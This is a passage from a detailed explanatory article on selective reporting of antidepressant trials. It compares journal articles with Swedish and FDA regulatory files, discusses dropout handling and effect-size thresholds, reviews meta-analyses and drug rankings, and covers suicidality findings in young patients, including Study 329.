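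More than half of the non-significant trials appeared only in pooled articles. Turner and colleagues later excluded pooled articles, a rule that would have raised the number of Swedish trials counted as unpublished from 4 to 17.

De Vries, Roest and colleagues, including Turner, checked what that exclusion had left out in *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* (2018). They took 105 trials of 16 antidepressants from FDA reviews, including most of the trials from the 2008 study, and found 32 without an article of their own. Of those, 23 had appeared in pooled articles. The drug companies were therefore right that many "unpublished" trials had been published in some form, but 21 of the 23 were negative.

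Only four of these 107 pooled articles gave separate results for the trials' original question, whether the drug beat placebo, and those four covered 5 of the 23 trials. Most of the articles addressed other matters, such as side effects or whether the drug worked better in women. Five reached a negative conclusion, always about side effects. Two trials of duloxetine (Lilly's Cymbalta) appeared in 44 and 36 articles. In the Swedish study, no drug had more than six pooled articles.

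De Vries and colleagues note that pooling is sometimes necessary because a single trial is too small to detect rare harms. That justifies some of the articles on side effects, but it doesn't explain why negative trials so rarely also had an article of their own.

### How leaving out dropouts raises the response rate

The third pattern was that the analyses in the journal articles usually left out patients who withdrew or couldn't be evaluated. The Swedish team's intention-to-treat analysis counted every such patient as a non-responder.

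Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to placebo. The drug causes nausea, so more people stop taking it.

| | Drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 100 | 100 | |
| Dropped out | 30 | 20 | |
| Finished | 70 | 80 | |
| Responded | 42 | 36 | |
| Response rate, intention-to-treat | 42% | 36% | 6 points |
| Response rate, per-protocol | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

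Both analyses count the same 78 responders. The per-protocol analysis divides the responders in each group by a smaller number of patients, which raises both response rates. The drug's rate rises more because the drug group lost more patients. Even if 25 people had dropped out of each group, the difference would have grown from 6 percentage points to 8.

A per-protocol analysis doesn't always favour the drug, because patients on placebo may drop out when they aren't getting better. If 40 placebo patients had dropped out in this example, and only 20 patients on the drug, the per-protocol response rates would have been 60% for placebo and 52.5% for the drug. A company that has both analyses can publish whichever one makes its drug look better.

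The two analyses also estimate different effects. According to *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026), intention-to-treat estimates the effect of prescribing a treatment, and per-protocol estimates its effect among people who keep taking it. A per-protocol analysis can't estimate that second effect reliably. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but they stop being comparable once patients leave for reasons connected to how they are doing.

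Intention-to-treat analysis can also be biased when outcomes are missing. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, warns that filling in missing outcomes avoids bias only under strong assumptions. Counting every dropout as a failure is a harsh assumption, since some patients who quit because of nausea may have been less depressed by then.

Evidence from other fields of medicine is mixed on how much dropouts distort results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* describes one study in which trials with a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, which typically leaves out some randomized patients, reported larger benefits than trials with a full one. Another study found no clear exaggeration of benefits in trials where more than 20% of patients dropped out.

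### What the articles left out

Companies gave the Swedish regulator at least two analyses in 41 of the 42 trial reports, so they nearly always had the intention-to-treat result. Only 24% of the stand-alone articles included it. Two articles gave both the intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses, and the rest gave only one, usually the more favourable per-protocol analysis.

In the most extreme case, the article reported a difference of 51 percentage points between drug and placebo. The intention-to-treat analysis of the same trial found no difference.

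Melander and colleagues don't explain how the article's figure was calculated, but leaving out dropouts could be enough to produce it. If each group had 30 patients and nine of them responded, both response rates would be 30%. Counting only 11 of the patients on the drug and 29 of those on placebo, including all nine responders in each group, would change the rates to 82% and 31%, a difference of 51 points. Any other numbers that produce this difference would also require leaving out at least half of the drug group, unless the article also used a different definition of response.

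Five other articles overstated the difference by 10 to 25 points, and the overstatement tended to be larger in smaller trials. By comparison, Melander, Salmonson and colleagues (2008) found in *A regulatory Apologia* that response rates in regulators' files on SSRIs and a related class of antidepressants were on average 16 points higher on the drug than on placebo. So choosing which patients to count could add about as much to a trial's result as the drug itself.

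### Why reporting mattered more than missing trials

To see how this affected the overall results, the team combined the trials of each drug, first using the companies' reports and then the published articles. The drugs generally looked better in the articles, and the difference was conspicuous for two of them. Drug 2 barely beat placebo in the full reports but looked about as good as most of its rivals in the articles. Drug 4 looked much better than the other four drugs in the articles, but not in the full reports.

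The published estimates for drugs 2 and 4 included data from every trial the companies had submitted, so the whole exaggeration came from how the articles reported the trials, not from missing trials. Melander and colleagues concluded that selective reporting was the main cause of bias in the published estimates. The evidence for that is very strong for drugs 2 and 4. It is weaker for the other three drugs, because 10 of the 42 trials had no usable response rates in the journals, and all 10 were trials of those drugs.

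By contrast, the averages in the 2008 study suggest that missing trials caused somewhat more of the inflation than altered reporting did. Much of the disagreement may come from how the two teams classified trials. The Swedish team treated a trial as published if its data appeared in a pooled article, so any exaggeration in that article counted as selective reporting. Turner and colleagues would have counted the same trial as missing. The two teams also measured benefit differently, and response rates are especially sensitive to how dropouts are handled.

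Drug 4 is the most worrying case for a doctor choosing between SSRIs. If the journals had exaggerated the effects of all five drugs equally, their ranking would still have been right. Because the exaggeration was uneven, even a doctor who read every article and spotted every duplicate would probably have chosen drug 4 without a good reason to prefer it.

### Full trial reports and FDA reviews

The Swedish team could do this because they had the companies' own reports, whereas Turner and colleagues had only the FDA staff's much less detailed assessments of such reports. Turner wrote in 2004 that the efficacy part of an FDA clinical review usually runs to tens of pages. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?* (2017) describes the company reports that the European regulator released on 17 trials of anaemia drugs. All but one were full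 reports, and the median length was 1,825 pages. Most included the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and lists of individual patients' results.

With documents like these, the Swedish team could get an intention-to-treat response rate for 41 of the 42 trials and see which analyses the company chose not to publish. An FDA review usually shows whether a trial succeeded on its primary outcome, which was enough to identify the 11 conflicting articles, but it may not contain the figures needed to recalculate a response rate. Researchers interviewed for *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data* also complained that the FDA blacks out much of what it posts.

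Few outsiders could have repeated the Swedish study at the time. *Evidence b(i)ased medicine?* (2003), a report on the study in the drug bulletin *Der Arzneimittelbrief*, says that regulators' files were "top secret" in Germany, whereas the Swedish agency could analyse its own and publish the results. The bulletin wanted the European Medicines Agency to become as open as Sweden's but thought that Europe was heading in the opposite direction. *Open data 5 years on* (2016) reports that the European agency had since begun releasing full trial reports on request, while the FDA still treated them as commercial secrets with few exceptions.

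FDA reviews have the big advantage that other people can read them, so anyone who doubts Turner and colleagues' verdict on a trial can look up the review. Melander and colleagues worked for the agency that had approved the five drugs, and they published neither the drugs' names nor the results of individual trials, so readers have to trust their figures. They declared no competing interests and had no outside funding.

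Readers can still work out much of what the code numbers hide, though. The 38 articles in the reference list are about fluvoxamine, citalopram, fluoxetine, paroxetine and sertraline. Melander and colleagues mention that the pooled article on drug 4 was presented as a review of multicentre controlled studies. The only title on the list that fits belongs to a 1985 article about fluoxetine, so drug 4 was probably fluoxetine (Prozac).

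That would be hard to reconcile with the 2008 study, in which Prozac's effect was exaggerated by 14%, one of the smallest figures among the 12 drugs. The two teams may have looked at different sets of Prozac trials. Another possible explanation is that Turner and colleagues excluded pooled articles, so they would not have counted the 1985 article.

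## What the complete FDA record says about how well the drugs work

The Swedish and American comparisons measured how far journal articles departed from regulators' files. The files can also show how much the drugs help, which matters more to patients. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to estimate an average effect size of 0.31, which they published in January 2008. A month later, Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues also used the FDA's files and reported 0.32 in *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*. They concluded that there was little evidence for prescribing antidepressants to any but the most severely depressed patients, unless other treatments had failed.

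### The results that the FDA didn't release

The FDA sent Kirsch and colleagues its reviews of 47 trials of six widely prescribed antidepressants. The reviews left out the average improvement in nine unsuccessful trials, although FDA reviewers had considered all nine adequate and well controlled.

The researchers found the averages for four of the nine trials on GlaxoSmithKline's online trial register, which covered paroxetine. They never found the averages for the other five, which were four trials of sertraline with 486 patients in total and one of citalopram with 274. They knew only that the drug hadn't shown a significant benefit in these five trials.

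Kirsch and colleagues left sertraline and citalopram out of their main analysis, which meant discarding good data from seven trials. Analysing only the trials with usable results would have recreated the bias they were trying to avoid, because the missing trials had all failed. Those trials accounted for 38% of the sertraline patients and 23% of the citalopram patients. Turner and colleagues had kept both drugs and filled in estimates where the FDA gave only "not significant", which involved guesswork.

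So the FDA's list of trials for these drugs was much more complete than the results it released. If GlaxoSmithKline hadn't posted its own results, Kirsch and colleagues would have had to drop paroxetine too, and only 19 trials would have remained.

The final analysis included 35 trials with 5,133 patients. Sixteen trials tested paroxetine, eight nefazodone, six venlafaxine and five fluoxetine. Most of the trials lasted six weeks.

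### The same effect size, different conclusions

Patients on the drugs improved by an average of 9.60 points on the Hamilton scale and patients on placebo by 7.80, a difference of 1.80 points. The placebo groups therefore had about 80% of the drug groups' improvement. Turner and Rosenthal described the two teams' effect sizes as "in excellent agreement", but this is mostly a check on the calculations, because the 2008 comparison included 33 trials of the same four drugs, taken from the same FDA reviews.

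Turner and colleagues concluded that each of the 12 drugs they studied was better than placebo, but by much less than the journals suggested. The 2004 depression guideline from Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) had treated a difference of 3 Hamilton points, or an effect size of 0.50, as clinically significant, meaning large enough to matter to patients. Kirsch and colleagues found that the drugs they studied fell short on both measures.

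### Why 1.80 points was probably too low

According to Horder, Matthews and Waldmann (2011), in *Placebo, Prozac and PLoS*, Kirsch and colleagues calculated the 1.80 points by averaging all the drug groups, averaging all the placebo groups, and subtracting one average from the other. A meta-analysis normally subtracts the placebo result from the drug result within each trial, then averages the differences.

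That can give the wrong answer when trials differ in how much everyone improves and in how many patients get the drug. Suppose there are two trials:

| | Patients on drug | Improvement on drug | Patients on placebo | Improvement on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 100 | 12 points | 100 | 9 points | 3 points |
| Trial B | 300 | 8 points | 100 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Groups averaged separately | 400 | 9 points | 200 | 7 points | 2 points |

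The drug was 3 points better than placebo in each trial, but it looks only 2 points better if you average all the drug patients across both trials and compare them with the average of all the placebo patients. This is because Trial B, where patients in both groups improved less, had three-quarters of the drug patients but only half of the placebo patients.

Horder and colleagues reproduced the published figure with this method, then reanalysed the same 35 trials by subtracting the placebo group's improvement from the drug group's within each trial. The difference rose to 2.40 points, and to 2.70 (95% confidence interval 1.95 to 3.44) with a random-effects model, which allows the drug's true effect to vary from trial to trial and gives small trials more weight.

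Leaving out the trials that companies hadn't published in full raised the figure to 3.37. A reviewer who relied on the published trials would therefore have put these drugs above NICE's 3-point threshold, but the drugs fall slightly below it when all the trials are included.

The reanalysis hardly changed the effect size. In *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants*, Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues (2013) applied several methods to the same trials and got effect sizes of 0.32 to 0.34. Kirsch and colleagues' own figures also suggest that 1.80 points was too low. Their averages imply that patients' improvements had a standard deviation of roughly 8 points, so an effect size of 0.32 would be about 2.6 points.

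Fountoulakis and colleagues' preferred estimate was 2.82 points, with an interval from 2.21 to 3.44, and they wrote that their results "conclude the debate" on whether antidepressants work. The results do show that the drugs beat placebo, which Kirsch and colleagues had also found. But the interval includes values above and below NICE's threshold of 3 points, so the results don't show whether the average benefit reaches it.

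### Whether 3 points is the right threshold

A threshold for clinical significance is useful because, with 3,292 patients on drugs and 1,841 on placebo, a difference of only half a point would have been statistically significant. Hardly anyone would take a drug with side effects for so small a benefit. Turner and Rosenthal also considered clinical significance important, in a passage quoted by Pyjamas in Bananas (2008), a blog that followed the dispute.

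The cut-off of 3 points, or 0.50, is much harder to defend. Ioannidis, who thought the drugs' benefits were exaggerated, still wrote that there was nothing absolute about 0.50. Horder and colleagues mention that Kirsch acknowledged, in a 2005 article he co-wrote, that the 3-point criterion was arbitrary.

The two versions of the threshold aren't equivalent either. With a standard deviation of 8 points, 3 points is an effect size of about 0.38, and an effect size of 0.50 is 4 points. Two of the four drugs, venlafaxine and paroxetine, met the 3-point threshold in Horder and colleagues' reanalysis, where they beat placebo by 3.54 and 3.38 points, but the effect sizes Kirsch and colleagues had calculated for them, 0.42 and 0.47, were below 0.50.

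NICE also reached a more favourable verdict when it counted the patients whose scores fell by at least half, rather than comparing scores in points. Pyjamas in Bananas quotes the guideline as finding strong evidence of a clinically significant advantage for SSRIs on this measure.

Both verdicts can describe the same data. Suppose patients start at 24 points and improve by an average of 8 points on placebo and 10.4 on the drug, with a standard deviation of 8. The difference is 2.4 points, below the threshold. If the improvements follow a bell curve, about 31% of placebo patients and 42% of drug patients will improve by the 12 points needed to halve their score. Everyone in this example gains the same 2.4 points from the drug, but it sounds more useful when described by response rates, because doctors would have to treat only about nine people for one more to halve their score. The extra responders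 are patients who would have fallen just short of 12 points on placebo. For this kind of reason, Kirsch and the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff have called the drugs' apparent superiority in response rates an illusion.

*Guidelines for the pharmacological acute treatment of major depression*, a critique of the German treatment guideline, agrees with Kirsch. It points out that the outcomes of patients on drugs and on placebo overlap by 88%, and argues that antidepressants don't meet even the most liberal criterion of clinical significance. The 88% overlap is another way of stating an effect size of 0.30. A drug that exactly met NICE's threshold of 0.50 would still have an overlap of about 80%.

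Another difficulty is that the Hamilton scale counts sleep and anxiety as well as mood. A sedative could therefore improve scores without treating depression, while a drug that lifts mood but disturbs sleep could worsen them. Horder and colleagues cite an analysis of eight fluoxetine trials in which the effect size was 0.37 on the full scale and 0.45 on six items that cover the core symptoms. In *One (effect) size does not fit at all*, Hieronymus, Jauhar and colleagues (2020) criticize cut-offs based on the total score. One proposed cut-off was 7 points, or an effect size of 0.875, which a drug could hardly reach unless nearly everyone who took it recovered.

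A better threshold would probably come from patients, because the FDA's files can show how large the average benefit is but not how much benefit is enough. National Elf Service's *Antidepressants* discusses research on the "smallest worthwhile difference", the smallest benefit for which patients would accept a treatment's burdens. This difference will vary with the side effects and the available alternatives.

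### Whether the drugs work better in severe depression

Kirsch and colleagues based their advice to reserve the drugs for the most severely depressed patients on comparisons between trials. The difference between drug and placebo was larger in trials whose patients started with higher Hamilton scores, and it reached an effect size of 0.50 where the average starting score was above about 28. They attributed this to a weaker response to placebo in those trials rather than a stronger response to the drugs.

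In all but one of the 35 trials, the patients' average starting score was at least 23, which is "very severe" under the scheme Kirsch and colleagues used. The exception was a fluoxetine trial that also included a moderately depressed group. So the trials contained almost no direct evidence about the milder depression for which Kirsch and colleagues discouraged antidepressants.

The explanation about placebo also depended on the unit of measurement. When Horder and colleagues used Hamilton points instead of effect sizes, the response to the drugs rose with severity while the response to placebo stayed roughly constant. The difference between drug and placebo reached 3 points at a starting score of about 26, close to the 25.5 of a typical trial. Pyjamas in Bananas' *Kirsch et al reply* (2008) mentions an earlier reanalysis that also found a clinically significant difference at a lower severity.

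A drug's effect is defined as the difference from placebo. If sicker patients improve as much as other patients on the drug but less on placebo, the drug has a larger effect on them.

Ioannidis raised the more basic problem that trials' average scores can't show whether sicker patients benefit more. A trial with an average starting score of 28 may include patients who scored 17, 27, 32 and 36. Trials with sicker patients might show larger effects even if, within each trial, the sicker patients benefited less. Only individual patients' scores could rule that out, and the FDA doesn't release them.

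FDA staff do have those scores. In *Response to acute monotherapy for major depressive disorder*, Stone, Yaseen and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 73,388 patients in 232 placebo-controlled trials that companies submitted to the agency between 1979 and 2016. Most of the team came from the FDA or had worked with its data, and Kirsch was a co-author. They found that the drugs' advantage over placebo grew by 0.09 points for each extra point of initial severity, from about 1.1 points for a patient who started at 16 to 2.5 points for one who started at 29.6.

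Kirsch and colleagues were therefore right in 2008 that the benefit grows with severity, but it grows slowly. Patients with higher starting scores improved more on both drug and placebo, which contradicts the claim that the placebo response fades as severity rises. By these estimates, even very severely depressed patients gain less than 3 points over placebo on average.

In the FDA data, small trials showed larger effects than big ones. This made Kirsch and colleagues' funnel plot lopsided, even though no trials were missing for the four drugs. They thought the small trials showed larger effects because their patients were sicker. Ioannidis suggested that choosing which patients to count can change a small trial's result more than a large one's. Fountoulakis and colleagues plotted the same trials and saw no asymmetry.

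### How reporting bias changed the ranking of drugs

Doctors have to choose which antidepressant to prescribe. Many trials compare antidepressants directly, but they don't cover every pair of drugs. A network meta-analysis can compare two drugs through a treatment that both have been tested against. If drug A is more effective than placebo by 0.40 and drug B by 0.30, A's estimated advantage over B is 0.10.

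Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud (2012), in *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, ran the same model twice on the data that Turner and colleagues had collected. The first run used the FDA's results for all 74 trials, and the second used the journals' results for the 51 published ones. The model also calculated each drug's probability of being the most effective of the 12:

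| Drug | FDA data | Journal data |
|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 33.9% | 41.0% |
| Venlafaxine XR | 25.7% | 14.9% |
| Venlafaxine | 19.3% | 7.7% |
| Paroxetine CR | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Mirtazapine | 7.3% | 30.2% |

Journal articles exaggerated mirtazapine's effect more than any other drug's. They also exaggerated venlafaxine's effect, but by less, so mirtazapine ranks above venlafaxine in the journals but below it in the FDA data.

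The twelve drugs can be compared in 66 pairs. Compared with the FDA data, the journal data reversed the order of 13 pairs and changed the estimated difference by at least 100% in 30. Those 30 changes are less serious than they sound, because many of the true differences are close to zero and a tiny change can double them. The number of statistically significant differences is more informative. The journal data showed nine, while the FDA data showed two. A doctor reading the journals would have seen much stronger evidence that some antidepressants work better than others.

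Missing trials and altered reporting distorted the results to a similar degree. Removing the unpublished trials while keeping the FDA's figures for the rest changed 19 of the 66 differences by at least 100%. Replacing the FDA's figures for the published trials with the journals' changed 21 by at least that much.

Trinquart and colleagues then tested what would happen if only one company had reported selectively. They used journal data for one drug and FDA data for the other 11, and repeated this for each drug. When they used journal data only for mirtazapine, its probability of being the best drug rose from 7.3% to 80.6%. The drug with journal data ranked first in five of the 12 runs, and two of those five drugs ranked eighth in the FDA data.

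Partial disclosure can therefore make a ranking of the drugs less accurate. If some companies disclose all their trials and others disclose only those with favourable results, a reviewer who uses everything available will favour the drugs of the companies that disclosed less.

### What the larger analyses found

*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) is a much larger network meta-analysis, covering 522 trials and 116,477 patients. The team, which included Turner and Ioannidis, searched regulators' and companies' websites as well as journals, asked manufacturers for unpublished results, and preferred unpublished figures when they conflicted with published ones. They obtained unpublished information on 52% of the trials.

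All 21 drugs beat placebo, with an average effect size of 0.30 (0.26 to 0.34). The odds of responding ranged from 1.37 times those on placebo for reboxetine to 2.13 times for amitriptyline. If 35 out of 100 patients respond to placebo, about 42 would respond to reboxetine and 53 to amitriptyline. The ranking calls for more caution than the average, because Cipriani and colleagues had unpublished information on only about half of the trials, and Trinquart and colleagues had shown that uneven disclosure can distort rankings. Cipriani and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate to very low.

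Hengartner and Plöderl (2018), in *Statistically Significant Antidepressant-Placebo Differences on Subjective Symptom-Rating Scales*, objected to how people received the result. They quote a spokesperson for Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists saying that the study "finally puts to bed the controversy on antidepressants". Newspapers reported the 0.30 as proof that antidepressants work, although it is slightly lower than the 0.32 from Kirsch and colleagues that had started much of the controversy ten years earlier. Fountoulakis, Hoschl and colleagues (2013), in *The media and intellectuals' response to medical publications*, list press coverage of that earlier study, including an article in the *Independent* reporting that antidepressants don't work.

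The FDA staff's patient-level analysis is the one that moves the estimate:

| Analysis | Trials | Effect size | Hamilton points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, 2008 | 74 | 0.31 | not given |
| Kirsch and colleagues, 2008 | 35 | 0.32 | 1.80 |
| Horder and colleagues, 2011 | the same 35 | not given | 2.70 |
| Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2013 | the same 35 | 0.34 | 2.82 |
| Cipriani and colleagues, 2018 | 522 | 0.30 | not given |
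| Stone and colleagues, 2022 (adults) | 232 in all | 0.24 | 1.82 |

An effect size of 0.24 is about a fifth lower than 0.31. Part of the reason may be that Stone and colleagues included trials of drugs whether or not the FDA had approved them for depression, as well as trials run after approval. Ioannidis predicted in 2008 that looking only at approved drugs would inflate the average. The lower figure fits that prediction but doesn't prove it, because the two datasets differ in other ways. For example, Turner and colleagues counted only approved doses, so if the larger database includes doses too low to work, those would also lower the average. A decline in newer trials is a less likely explanation, since Stone and colleagues found no trend over time after adjusting for the patients' age, sex and severity.

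The 1.82-point difference happens to be almost the same as Kirsch and colleagues' original figure. This doesn't show that their method was right, because the correct average for their own 35 trials was around 2.7. But Kirsch (2019), in *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, could fairly say that the main finding, a small average difference between drug and placebo, had held up.

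*Are antidepressants held to a different standard?* (2026) argues that modest average benefits can still matter in a chronic or recurrent illness. It takes its estimate of the benefit from existing network meta-analyses.

Stone and colleagues could also examine something that no outsider could see in the FDA's reviews, which was how the benefit was spread among patients. Their best-fitting model divided patients into three overlapping groups:

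| Type of response | Average improvement | Share on drug | Share on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16.0 points | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| Non-specific | 8.9 points | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimal | 1.7 points | 12.2% | 21.5% |

Multiplying each group's improvement by its share of patients gives an average of about 9.8 points on the drugs and 8.0 on placebo, which reproduces the small overall difference. In this model, the difference comes mainly from about 15 in 100 patients who have a large response on the drug that they wouldn't have had on placebo. Most of the others would have done about as well without the drug. If that is right, comparing the average benefit with 3 points is a poor way to judge the drugs, because few patients experience it.

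The model's three groups come from fitting curves to patients' scores, and nobody can yet predict who will have a large response. Some patients may also have guessed from the side effects that they were on the real drug and improved because they expected to. Stone and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they doubted it explained the whole effect. They thought patients could recognize mirtazapine, trazodone and bupropion more easily than the other drugs, yet those three didn't have larger effects.

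## Trials in children and adolescents, and harms missing from journals

Unpublished trials in adults made antidepressants look weaker but still better than placebo, while unpublished data on children and adolescents changed the conclusions about several drugs. In 2004, Craig Whittington and colleagues at University College London compared the published trials of newer antidepressants in patients under 18 with data that a British expert committee had released. They wrote that the published evidence alone might have led them to recommend paroxetine, sertraline and venlafaxine, at least tentatively. After adding the committee's data, they thought only fluoxetine (Prozac) did more good than harm.

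The comparisons in adults had mostly been about how well the drugs worked. Whittington's team also looked at harms, and the most worrying possibility was that the drugs made some young patients suicidal.

### Two reviews of the same drugs

The team was helping to write a guideline on childhood depression for NICE, which relied on published evidence. They asked every company that made antidepressants for unpublished data, and none sent any.

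Meanwhile, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised Britain's drug regulator, was reviewing the same drugs because of concerns about suicidal behaviour and withdrawal reactions. The committee had access to unpublished trials and put a summary of them online. On its advice, the regulator told doctors not to start depressed patients under 18 on any SSRI except fluoxetine.

Whittington's team analysed the published trials first and then added the committee's figures. Their measure of the effect on symptoms was similar to Hedges's g but with the sign reversed, so a negative number means the drug did better than placebo. They also counted serious adverse events, which are those that lead to death, a hospital stay or significant disability.

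| Drug | Effect on symptoms in published trials | What the committee's data added | Verdict with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | −0.43 | Suicidal behaviour: 3.6% on the drug, 3.8% on placebo | Favourable |
| Paroxetine | −0.21 | Two trials, bringing the effect on symptoms to −0.07 | Unfavourable |
| Sertraline | −0.28 | Remission rates that the article had left out | Unfavourable |
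| Citalopram | No published trials | Two trials, with suicide attempts at 7.1% on the drug and 3.6% on placebo | Unfavourable |
| Venlafaxine | 0.25 (33 patients) | Two trials, with suicide-related events at 7.7% on the drug and 0.6% on placebo | Unfavourable |

Two published trials of fluoxetine with 315 patients showed a benefit. For every six patients treated, one more recovered than would have on placebo. The articles had no data on suicidal behaviour, but the committee's figures showed no sign of an increase.

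**Paroxetine.** In the one published trial, 61% of patients on paroxetine recovered, compared with 46% on placebo. The two unpublished trials had 478 patients. The committee gave symptom scores for 203 of them, and those on paroxetine did no better than those on placebo. It gave response rates for only one of the trials, 60% on paroxetine and 58% on placebo. Across all the data, serious adverse events affected 12% of patients on paroxetine and 4.4% on placebo.

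The published article had reported that risk. Its rates of serious adverse events were 11.8% and 2.3%, a wider gap than in the unpublished trials. Adding the unpublished trials changed the conclusion mainly because it removed most of the apparent benefit that might have justified the risk.

**Sertraline.** The committee had no sertraline trials beyond the two published together in one article. The article reported a modest benefit, but it gave no remission rates and did not show that the two trials disagreed. According to the committee's data, 38% of patients in one trial recovered on sertraline and 44% on placebo, while in the other 66% recovered on sertraline and 54% on placebo. Combined, these figures gave little support for a benefit.

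**Citalopram.** Neither of the two citalopram trials had been published in a journal when the team searched. In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) describe a citalopram trial that did get published. Nine of its patients received citalopram without proper blinding, and the protocol required the analysis to exclude them. The article included eight of them and reported a significant benefit (P = 0.038). Without those eight, P was 0.052.

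The only published trial of venlafaxine had 40 patients and showed no benefit. In the two unpublished trials, which had 334 patients, 10.1% of those on venlafaxine quit because of side effects, compared with 3.0% on placebo. There were 14 suicide-related events among 182 patients on venlafaxine and 1 among 179 on placebo.

The team judged a clinically important benefit from citalopram or venlafaxine unlikely, even though the drugs' effects in the unpublished data (−0.34 and −0.29, respectively) were statistically significant and about as large as the average of 0.31 that Turner and colleagues found in adults. The case against these two drugs therefore depended a lot on the harms, for which the evidence was thinner.

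### How much a few events can show

The estimated risk of suicide-related events on venlafaxine was about 14 times that on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 104). The placebo group had only one event, and a second would have cut the estimate to about 7. The venlafaxine figures also included patients from a 24-week study with no placebo group, so the comparison was not purely between randomised groups.

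For paroxetine, sertraline and citalopram, suicidal events were more common on the drug than on placebo, but each confidence interval included the possibility of no difference. None of the trials was designed to measure suicidal behaviour. Whittington's team acknowledged these limitations but argued that a possible increase in suicide risk should discourage the use of a drug with no clear benefit.

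### The FDA's analysis and the boxed warning

The FDA pooled trials of many drugs in 2004 to get around the small numbers in individual trials. Different trials had recorded similar suicidal events under different names, so the agency first commissioned suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events by one set of rules. The experts did not know which treatment each patient had received.

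Spielmans and colleagues report that, across 23 trials in young people, the odds of suicidality (suicidal thoughts or behaviour) were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). If 2% of patients on placebo had such an event, about 3.4% of those on the drugs would. The odds of agitation or hostility were 1.79 times as high on the drugs.

Nobody in these trials died by suicide. That is only limited reassurance, because most of the trials excluded patients who were already suicidal, and staff saw the participants more often than a family doctor would.

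In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, about suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents. It extended the warning to young adults in 2006.

### Whether the warning did more harm than good

Critics of the warning argue that it scared doctors and parents away from a useful treatment and so led to more suicides. Gibbons and colleagues made the most influential version of this argument in 2007. They pointed out that youth suicides in the US rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, as regulators were raising concerns about the drugs, and predicted a further rise as prescriptions fell.

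Spielmans and colleagues object that the boxed warning came in October 2004, too late to explain most of that year's increase in suicides, and that the predicted further rise in 2005 did not occur. Gibbons and colleagues also used Dutch figures, in which youth suicides rose from 34 in 2003 to 51 in 2005, but numbers that small vary a lot from year to year.

A later study linked the warning to more suicide attempts, but it counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs instead of attempts. In US data, about a third of such poisonings weren't suicide attempts, and the measure missed 60% of attempts. Prescriptions among the young people in that study had fallen by less than one percentage point.

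In *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* (2018), Brent, Gibbons and colleagues defend the drugs on other grounds. They estimate that about 11 times as many young people respond to an antidepressant as develop suicidal events. They also cite a study in which suicide attempts were most frequent just before treatment began, and take this as a sign that the drugs protect patients. But they mention that an attempt is a common reason for starting treatment, and that alone would produce a peak beforehand. Gibbons has served as an expert witness for three antidepressant makers and for the US Department of Justice.

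Correlations between national prescription and suicide rates are weak evidence for either side. In a Swedish study, higher antidepressant sales were associated with fewer suicides, but the association was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for unemployment and alcohol sales. Among people up to 25, higher sales were associated with more suicides. Spielmans and colleagues also cite recent US data in which prescriptions and youth suicides rose together, but both could equally have risen because more young people were depressed.

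The randomised trials are much better evidence that the drugs increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in some young patients. They can't show whether the warning led to more deaths, because that depends on who went untreated and what would have happened to them on the drugs.

### Two counts of the same suicidal events

The US government-funded Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study is probably the best single trial on this question. It assigned 439 adolescents to fluoxetine, placebo, talking therapy, or therapy plus fluoxetine. In the first 12 weeks, 10 of the 109 patients on fluoxetine alone had a suicidal event (9.2%), compared with 3 of the 112 on placebo (2.7%). The difference was statistically significant, so fluoxetine looked worse on suicidality than it had in the British committee's data.

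A later article by the trial's investigators reported suicidal events over 36 weeks in 16 patients in the fluoxetine group and 12 in the placebo group, a difference that wasn't significant. Of the 12 placebo patients, 9 were taking an SSRI when the event happened. Some had left the trial and got a prescription elsewhere, and others had started medication after the placebo phase ended. The investigators counted them under placebo because that was their original group. A note under a table reported that, among patients still on their assigned treatment, those taking fluoxetine had significantly more events (P = 0.02).

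Here the intention-to-treat approach made a harm harder to see, because some patients in the placebo group were taking the same kind of drug. A trial of escitalopram had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its articles listed 11 suicidal events on the drug and 9 on placebo, but two of the nine placebo events involved patients who had left the trial and were taking escitalopram.

The government trial also found a substantial benefit. Brent and colleagues give response rates of 61% on fluoxetine and 35% on placebo. For every 100 adolescents, about 26 more responded on fluoxetine than on placebo, and six or seven more had a suicidal event, which could be a thought without an act. That ratio of about 4 to 1 is much less favorable than 11 to 1, although many families might still accept it.

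### Study 329

The one published paroxetine trial in Whittington's comparison is known as Study 329. *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, in Psychiatric News, reports that the trial assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, placebo or imipramine (an older antidepressant). The 2001 article on the trial in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

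The article's own data gave only weak support for that. Whittington's team calculated an effect of −0.21 on the Hamilton scale, with a confidence interval that included zero. The number of suicidal events depended on who was counting:

| Count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Experts working for the FDA | 8 | not given | not given |
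| Independent reanalysis, 2015 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

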